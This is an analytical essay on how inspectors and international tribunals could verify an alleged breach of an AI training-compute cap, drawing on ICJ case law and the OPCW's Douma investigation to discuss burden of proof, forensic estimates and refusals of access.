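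The argument is strongest against continuous monitoring of a country's whole AI industry. An inspection of one past run reveals less, particularly when the developer has already published the result. It could still expose the customers of the 25 disputed servers, so State B's objection would be reasonable if any of those customers were military.

Daley's technical answer is "filterability", which means separating the fact the inspectors need from everything else and letting the inspected state check that the inspectors took nothing more. The yes-or-no comparison is a small example. Daley says researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but that nobody has shown the approach would protect a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

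The choice of inspectors matters as much as the technology. The draft working paper on low-trust verification suggests that inspection teams consist of people with diverse backgrounds who watch one another. UNSCOM's history is a good reason for the technical body to employ its inspectors directly. The body should also keep the raw findings to itself, contrary to the draft's data-sharing rule.

Arrangements for the accuser's observer need particular care. In one British exercise, the organisers gave the person playing the observer a list of intelligence to collect. The host responded by confining him to a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse the host of hiding essential information. An observer in State B's hall should be able to confirm that the inspectors followed the agreed procedure without seeing the files.

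These measures can slow Daley's circle, but he doesn't expect them to end it. State A would have to accept some uncertainty in return for access. If State A reserves the right to ask another question whenever it is dissatisfied with an answer, State B has little reason to agree to the first list of questions.

### Four possible outcomes

The OPCW's inspectors report facts, and its Executive Council decides what follows from them. An AI agreement should keep the same division but require the inspectors to place their findings in one of four categories:

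| Outcome | What it means | How it might happen here |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Reliable records put the training above the cap | The job schedule, power readings and checkpoints show all 44 servers training the model on 25 trillion tokens |
| Refuted | A complete and tested history puts it below the cap | Reruns support a history of 10 trillion tokens from random values to the published file |
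| Inconclusive | The evidence fits both accounts | The operator had routinely deleted the records of the 25 servers before anyone complained |
| Obstructed | The host prevented a check it had a duty to allow | The operator wiped the 25 servers after the notice arrived |

Confirmation may be rare. Tucker's experts thought that a violator would almost certainly refuse to let inspectors into a building with obvious proof inside.

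They also noted that an inspection may end without an answer if the inspectors' instructions are too vague or if the two sides fail to agree on how much access the question requires. State A can reduce the risk of vague instructions by asking what the 25 servers did during the declared run rather than whether State B is "developing dangerous AI".

Whether an inspection was obstructed or only inconclusive depends on when State B acted and what the agreement required of it. Inspectors should not treat the deletion of records as obstruction if State B deleted them under an ordinary policy that the agreement allowed, but they should if it deleted them after the notice, whatever the files contained. The agreement's rules on breach determine the legal effect of obstruction. The inspectors' job is to record what they asked for, what State B refused, what alternative it offered and whether that alternative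 answered the question.

The same care is necessary when State B withholds access to something. If it refuses to open one customer's server but then provides invoices and query records that account for the server's use, a finding of "refuted" is still possible. If it offers no alternative and the server could have settled the question, the refusal should count as obstruction.

### Why finding nothing does not clear the developer

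An inspection that finds no sign of a violation, such as incriminating data on the facility's disks, does not by itself refute the accusation. To refute it, the inspectors need a positive account of how the developer trained the model.

In the invented figures used earlier, State A puts the probability of a breach at 76%, and records at the declared site would reveal an actual breach 60% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing there, the probability falls to about 56%. If they instead search one of five equally likely hidden buildings perfectly and find nothing, it falls only to about 72%, because the other four remain unsearched.

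Even a genuine refutation covers only the published model. The developer could still have trained an illegal teacher model elsewhere, or a larger model that it never published.

Tucker's experts advised the accuser to explain that an inspection which finds no proof of a violation does not establish full compliance. This is fair as long as State A does not use it to avoid withdrawing any accusation. Before the inspectors set out, State A should say which findings would make it withdraw the charge against this model, and it should do so if the inspectors report those findings.

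## Proving a breach with technical evidence

After the inspectors report, State A may ask for a ruling that State B broke the agreement. The agreement's council could make that ruling, or the two states could go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The ICJ has heard cases involving disputed science and events on territory that one side could not search, so its judgments give some idea of how State A's evidence would fare.

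### Burden and standard of proof

The state that alleges a fact normally has to prove it, so State A loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States alleged that Iran had fired the missile that hit a tanker near Kuwait in 1987. The ICJ rejected the claim for insufficient evidence, although Iran had not shown who else might have fired the missile.

The Court makes some allowance for facts that only one side can document. In the *Diallo* case of 2010, it reasoned that a claimant can hardly prove that officials failed to follow a procedure, but the officials can usually produce documents showing that they did. By the same reasoning, if State A alleges that State B never declared a run, State B should produce the declaration.

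The standard of proof is how convinced the judges must be. The Court's Statute does not set one, and the Court has used different phrases in different cases, from a balance of probabilities to "fully conclusive" evidence. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in *Oil Platforms* that the UN's main court should say what standard it was applying. It can also be hard to predict what evidence will satisfy the Court. In the same case, a mine had damaged an American frigate in 1988, and other mines from the same waters had serial numbers that matched Iranian stock. The judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

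Lineage tests could leave State A in a similar position. They may show convincingly that two models are related without showing who trained the second one, or when.

### Inferring what happened on another state's territory

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu, and 44 sailors died. Britain's main arguments were that Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, and that Albania must in any case have known about them. The International Court of Justice's ruling, *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), is still the usual starting point on indirect evidence.

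Britain failed to prove connivance. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships, but the Court held that such a serious charge required more certainty than his testimony provided.

In the Corfu Channel case, Britain proved that Albania knew about the mines in its waters. The International Court of Justice said that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knows what happens there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But this control often prevents the accusing state from obtaining direct proof, so it may rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided that the inferences "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

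Albania's behaviour was part of that evidence. Albania had watched the strait closely and fired on passing ships. When it learned of the minefield, it protested about the British minesweepers but not the mines, and opened no inquiry.

The rest of the evidence came from an experiment in which experts appointed by the Court took a blacked-out boat past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night. From the post, they heard its engine at 1,800 metres and could see it at up to about 1,900 metres. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours to lay the mines and would have passed within about 500 metres of the coast. The Court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5. One of the dissenters, Judge Zoričić, objected that nobody knew what the weather had been or whether the lookouts had been doing their job.

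State A could use the same reasoning, because State B controls the data hall and the developer's records. But although the Court relaxed its rules on the kind of evidence Britain could use, it still required a high degree of certainty. The experts also tested the conditions most favourable to Albania's defence. State A's laboratory should likewise test its method on compliant models that are especially likely to look overtrained, such as ones distilled from a much stronger teacher.

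Britain had found the minefield by sweeping the strait without Albania's consent, and argued that the evidence might otherwise have disappeared. The Court rejected this defence and ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still relied on the minefield as evidence. State A should be careful about reading this as permission to hack into the developer's servers, because it would have to answer for its own breach. State B could also say that State A had planted the files, whereas Britain could point to a French naval officer who had watched the sweep.

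### Graver charges and better sources

The International Court of Justice stated its strictest standard of proof in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), in which Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. The Court held that charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive", and that the same standard applies to proving that the accused state was responsible. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

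The International Court of Justice found that Bosnia had not proved that Serbia committed genocide, but that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica and had failed to cooperate fully with the tribunal prosecuting war crimes in the former Yugoslavia.

State A should charge a false declaration, a denial of access and a run above the cap separately. A careless developer might cause a false declaration, so an ordinary standard of proof seems appropriate. A run above the cap is more serious because, under MIRI's draft, it could in the extreme case lead to an attack, so judges would have good reason to require something close to conclusive proof.

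In *Armed Activities*, a 2005 judgment on Uganda's military intervention in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice explained how it weighs evidence. It was cautious about material prepared specially for the case or drawn from a single source. It preferred evidence produced at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge of them. It gave particular weight to admissions against a state's own interest and to testimony from people whom experienced judges had cross-examined.

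By these criteria, the forensic report starts at a disadvantage because State A's laboratory wrote it for the dispute. Ten newspaper articles about the report would not strengthen it. The hall's job schedule would be much stronger evidence, since the operator's software produced it during the run. An engineer's message complaining at the time that the run had gone over the cap would be stronger still.

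### Judges and disputed science

Argentina complained in *Pulp Mills* that a mill in Uruguay was polluting the river between the two countries. Both sides submitted extensive scientific material, but some of their scientists addressed the Court as members of the legal teams, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The Court said it would have found them more useful as expert witnesses. It then assessed the data itself. Its 2010 judgment held that Uruguay had broken its duties to notify and consult, but found no conclusive evidence that it had breached its duties to protect the river.

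Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented. They thought the Court was not equipped to choose between complex scientific claims on its own, and that it should have appointed experts or had the parties' experts cross-examined. They also criticised the Court's practice of consulting experts privately, because the parties could not respond to what those experts said.

The dissent is persuasive, and the problem would be worse with a forensic compute estimate, because the methods are less established than those for measuring phosphorus in a river. If judges had to choose between two conflicting reports on scaling laws without help, they would probably decide the case on the burden of proof, and State A would lose. Appealing to the danger of superintelligence would not change this, since the Court also said in *Pulp Mills* that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof.

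The Court handled experts better in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Japan was killing whales under permits for scientific research, and Australia argued that the programme was not really for that purpose. Experts for both sides submitted written statements and answered questions from opposing counsel and the judges. Japan's own expert, Lars Walløe, conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they calculated the number of whales they needed. The Court ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4.

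The judges asked whether the programme's design was reasonable in relation to its stated aims, without having to settle how whale research ought to be done, and the unexplained sample sizes counted against it. Opposing counsel could similarly ask why State A's laboratory chose those reference models, when it settled on its correction for data quality, and what the estimate would have been without that correction. The laboratory could answer these questions if it had fixed its method before seeing the results, but would struggle otherwise.

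More recently, the Court has appointed its own experts. In a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua decided in 2018, two experts visited a stretch of coast to check whether a water channel still existed. They found that it did not, and the Court relied on their finding. Experts who visit a site are similarly well suited to counting chips or comparing hashes.

Statistical estimates have been less persuasive. When the Court was deciding how much Uganda owed the Congo, one of the four experts it appointed used mortality surveys to estimate that the conflict had caused millions of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in peacetime. The Congo had claimed 180,000 civilian deaths. In its 2022 judgment, the Court put the number for which Uganda owed reparation at between 10,000 and 15,000, even though it said it could be more flexible about proof when setting compensation than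 when establishing responsibility. The estimate of excess deaths did not show which deaths Uganda had caused. A compute estimate has a similar weakness, because it compares State B's model with other models and is not direct evidence of what State B's developer did.

Court-appointed experts could still test State A's method on models whose training history only they knew. Suppose the method wrongly places a compliant model above the cap with probability q. The chance that it makes no such mistake in n independent trials is

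(1 − q)^n

If q, the share of compliant developers the method would wrongly flag, were 14%, the method would still have about a 5% chance of passing 20 trials without a mistake. Twenty clean trials therefore can't rule out an error rate as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 clean trials. Too few models near the cap have verified training records for that many trials, and the experts would have to justify applying results from smaller models to larger ones. For some years, a forensic estimate is therefore unlikely to satisfy the Court's strictest standard without other evidence.

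### How the OPCW names perpetrators

The OPCW has investigated attacks in places its inspectors often could not visit. Its Fact-Finding Mission established whether chemical weapons were used in Syria. A separate Investigation and Identification Team, created after a vote by member states in June 2018, tries to establish who used them.

The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which it defines as a sufficient and reliable body of information. The International Criminal Court uses the same phrase for issuing an arrest warrant, but requires the much higher standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

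The OPCW team also does not rule on whether a state violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its coordinator explained in 2023 that the organisation's policy-making bodies decide that, while courts decide criminal responsibility. Findings on this lower standard can still have serious consequences. In April 2021, after the team had blamed the Syrian air force for earlier attacks, member states suspended Syria's voting rights. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported that member states restored them only in July 2026.

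According to the OPCW's report on Douma (2023), its investigators send physical samples to designated laboratories, which must pass the OPCW's proficiency tests. They also keep a chain of custody, a record of who held each sample from collection to analysis. An outside party had collected one piece of concrete the day after the attack, and the investigators had to reconstruct the sample's movements over more than three months before they could rely on the results.

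An AI agreement should copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's system of designated laboratories. Every year, the technical body could send each laboratory models whose training history it doesn't know, and drop any laboratory whose error ranges proved too narrow. Chain of custody is simpler for published weights, because inspectors can use a hash to check whether anyone has altered the file. Chain of custody is still essential for checkpoints that inspectors find on a server, since the inspected state may claim that someone planted them.

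### The finding on Douma

On 7 April 2018, the Syrian army was trying to retake Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. That evening, people in a residential building died in what rescuers and doctors described as a gas attack. The Fact-Finding Mission concluded in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Its mandate did not include naming the attacker.

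In January 2023, the identification team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on residential buildings, and that gas from one of them had killed 43 people whom the team could name. Syria and Russia claimed that rebels and rescue workers had staged the attack.

Part of the chemical case rested on a method that came out of the investigation. Chlorine gas disappears within hours but leaves traces in the materials it touches. In conifer wood from both buildings, laboratories found bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol, and the team treated the two compounds together as a signature of the gas. Nobody had described this signature in the scientific literature before the attack.

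A laboratory treated parts of the wood samples from Douma with concentrated chlorine to rank how much gas each sample had already been exposed to. Trichlorophenol rose about fivefold in the heavily exposed wood and a hundredfold in the wood with little exposure. The heavily exposed pieces came from floor level, where a gas heavier than air would collect. The team also compared concrete from the building with a control sample from 20 metres away, considered bleach and pesticides as alternative sources, and had a copper wire analysed for corrosion. These results all pointed to chlorine gas.

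The team supported the wood test with other evidence, which is a good example to follow when using a new forensic method. State A's laboratory could likewise train a small model the way State B describes, check whether doing so leaves the traces State B claims, and compare the results with a test that relies on different assumptions.

### The objections to the Douma investigation

In May 2019, a group that disputed the attack published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW employee, who thought it more likely that the cylinders were placed by hand than that they fell from the air. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), a blog post highly critical of the objectors, the OPCW had told Henderson to give his work to the identification team because it concerned who was responsible. The team later commissioned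 drop tests from two institutions, simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and concluded that the cylinders had come from the air.

The objection about toxicology is harder to dismiss. German military toxicologists whom the OPCW consulted in June 2018 reportedly said that the deaths did not look like chlorine poisoning, because the victims had collapsed close together and foamed at the mouth very quickly. The Fact-Finding Mission's final report did not mention this opinion. Brendan Whelan, an inspector who had worked on the investigation, protested about the omission in letters to the Director-General. Aaron Maté writes in *‘Highly Protected’* that the OPCW has now confirmed the omission in a legal dispute with Whelan. Maté has long argued that the attack was staged, but he quotes the OPCW itself as saying that the published report left out information from toxicologists.

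The OPCW replied that Henderson and Whelan had incomplete information and were wrong. The National quoted Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, as saying in 2020 that they "could not accept that their views are not backed by evidence". The identification team gave a more useful answer three years later. It gave anonymised accounts from 55 people to a toxicologist who had never worked on the case, and obtained two independent models of how the gas had spread. It concluded that chlorine had entered the building in very high concentrations and had killed the victims.

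Whelan had also challenged the OPCW's decision to censure him for breaching confidentiality. The administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, awarded him €20,000. As Al-Bab points out, the tribunal ruled on the OPCW's disciplinary procedure and did not decide what had happened in Douma, but supporters called the ruling a vindication when it attracted public attention in April 2026.

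The omission has nevertheless hurt the OPCW. *Latest Communication with the new OPCW Director General regarding the unfinished business* (Robinson, 2026) includes a letter to the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior. The letter quotes Brazil telling the Executive Council that leaving out the toxicologists' opinions may have affected "the robustness of the conclusions", and calls for the release of the full interviews, expert reports and engineering data.

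The physical evidence and the later investigation make the official account much more likely than staging. Someone staging the scene with bleach would have had to imitate how a heavy gas spreads through a building, in materials that nobody knew inspectors would sample. But the Fact-Finding Mission should have reported the toxicologists' view and explained why it disagreed. Similarly, if one of State A's laboratories found that the run was below the cap and State A left this out, State B could fairly cite the omission to challenge all the other evidence.

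The change of government in Syria has improved inspectors' access. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that inspectors had confirmed the destruction of aerial bombs there for the first time since 2014. In November, Syria's emergencies minister said that his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and opened sites that inspectors could not previously enter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Investigators may learn more about Douma from those documents, but they can't re-examine the two cylinders, because Assad's government told the OPCW in 2021 that both had been destroyed.

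### What a refusal proves

Assad's government refused to let the identification team visit Douma, although it had a duty to cooperate. International bodies have usually not treated such a refusal as proof of guilt, and the team based its conclusions on the samples, witnesses and other material it could obtain.

In *Corfu Channel*, the Court asked Britain for naval orders that might have shown whether its ships had been sent to spy on Albania's defences. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The Court said it could not infer anything from the refusal that differed from what had actually happened at sea. Almost sixty years later, Bosnia wanted complete copies of defence council minutes that Serbia had partly blacked out, but the Court did not order Serbia to produce them. The Court noted Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions, but did not find Serbia responsible for committing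 genocide. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh wrote in his dissent that the Court should have asked for the documents, or at least made it easier for Bosnia to prove its case without them.

His objection has some force, because a state that can suppress the decisive document without penalty will usually do so. But states also have secrets worth protecting. Britain's naval orders might have revealed nothing illegal and still have been useful to an enemy. State B may likewise refuse to open a server because there are military files on it.

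A tribunal can reduce this problem by first offering a way to check the evidence without exposing the secret. A court-appointed expert could examine the server alone and report only whether it took part in the disputed run. If State B rejects that as well, the military files are a much weaker excuse, and the tribunal could infer that the server's records would not have helped State B's defence. Before inferring a run above the cap, it should require independent evidence that supports the same conclusion, as the Court did with Albania. The evidence also has to concern the fact being inferred. If the server had room for only a tenth of the suspected training, State B's refusal to open it is little reason to believe that the whole run took place.

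If the agreement gave inspectors a right to see the server, State A can also claim that the refusal was itself a breach, as the IAEA's Board did with North Korea.

### Legal phrases are not percentages

The ICJ has never attached a number to the phrase "fully conclusive", and judges who agree on the words may have different levels of confidence in mind. State A's lawyers therefore cannot show that their evidence meets this standard just by citing the laboratory's 98% probability that the declaration was false.

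The laboratory's figure also doesn't account for how often developers cheat, so a tribunal that adopted it would be ignoring the base rate. To correct the figure, the tribunal would have to assume a base rate, because nobody has measured it.

Even "more likely than not" requires more than a probability above 50%. Suppose 60% of the models published in some country had broken the cap. A model picked at random would then have a 60% chance of being illegal, but no fair tribunal would rule against its developer without evidence about that model. Judges also want to know whether the obvious checks have been made, so a 90% probability from a single untested method is less convincing than the same figure after several independent checks.

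When a breach has several elements, the probability that all of them are true can be much lower than the probability of each one. If State A is 90% sure of the compute figure, 90% sure of the date and 90% sure that State B was responsible, and the three are independent, the chance that all are true is about 73%. Courts usually decide each fact separately and don't multiply the probabilities. State A should give the tribunal its probabilities and the assumptions behind them, and let the judges decide whether the evidence as a whole meets the legal test.

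### State A's case with three sets of evidence

These are judgements about what a careful tribunal could reasonably find, and they assume that State A has dealt with the innocent explanations:

| Charge | Forensic estimate alone | Estimate, with servers wiped after notice | Estimate, with matching checkpoints and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False declaration | Reasonable grounds, if two laboratories agree | More likely than not | Fully conclusive |
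| Run above the cap | Grounds for suspicion only | Reasonable grounds, perhaps more likely than not | Fully conclusive, if the records are authentic |
| Denial of access | Does not arise | Fully conclusive | Does not arise |

State A can use the estimate alone to support an accusation of a false declaration, but the laboratory's range extends both below and above the cap, so a tribunal could not rule out that the run was legal. If the method later does well in blind trials and the whole range narrows to values above the cap, State A could reasonably ask the tribunal for a stronger finding.

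Suppose instead that the operator wiped the 25 disputed servers after the inspectors gave notice. State A would have the estimate, a hall with enough chips for the suspected run, and an attempt to hide what some of the chips had been used for. If the power readings also looked like training and State B could not name a single customer for those servers, a tribunal might well find it more likely than not that a run above the cap had taken place. State B could still say it was hiding smuggled chips or military work. Unless State A could exclude those explanations, the evidence would not meet the *Corfu Channel* test of leaving no room for reasonable doubt.

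With matching checkpoints, the tribunal would no longer have to infer the number of training tokens from the finished model. Suppose inspectors find a sequence of checkpoints that starts from random values and ends with the published file, along with a log of 25 trillion tokens. Experts rerun samples of the training and get the recorded results. The 6ND formula then puts the training compute at 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP. The run could have stayed under the cap only if the log overstated the tokens by a fifth, and a developer has no obvious reason to forge records that incriminate it.

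Besides a match between the last checkpoint and the published file, the tribunal would need the log and the earlier checkpoints to show how much compute the run used, and a sound chain of custody to rule out planted files. It would also need dated hashes or invoices showing that the training took place after the cap took effect. Under MIRI's draft, each state promises to prevent such runs anywhere in its jurisdiction, so State A would not have to prove that State B's government knew about the run, whereas Britain had to prove that Albania knew about the mines.
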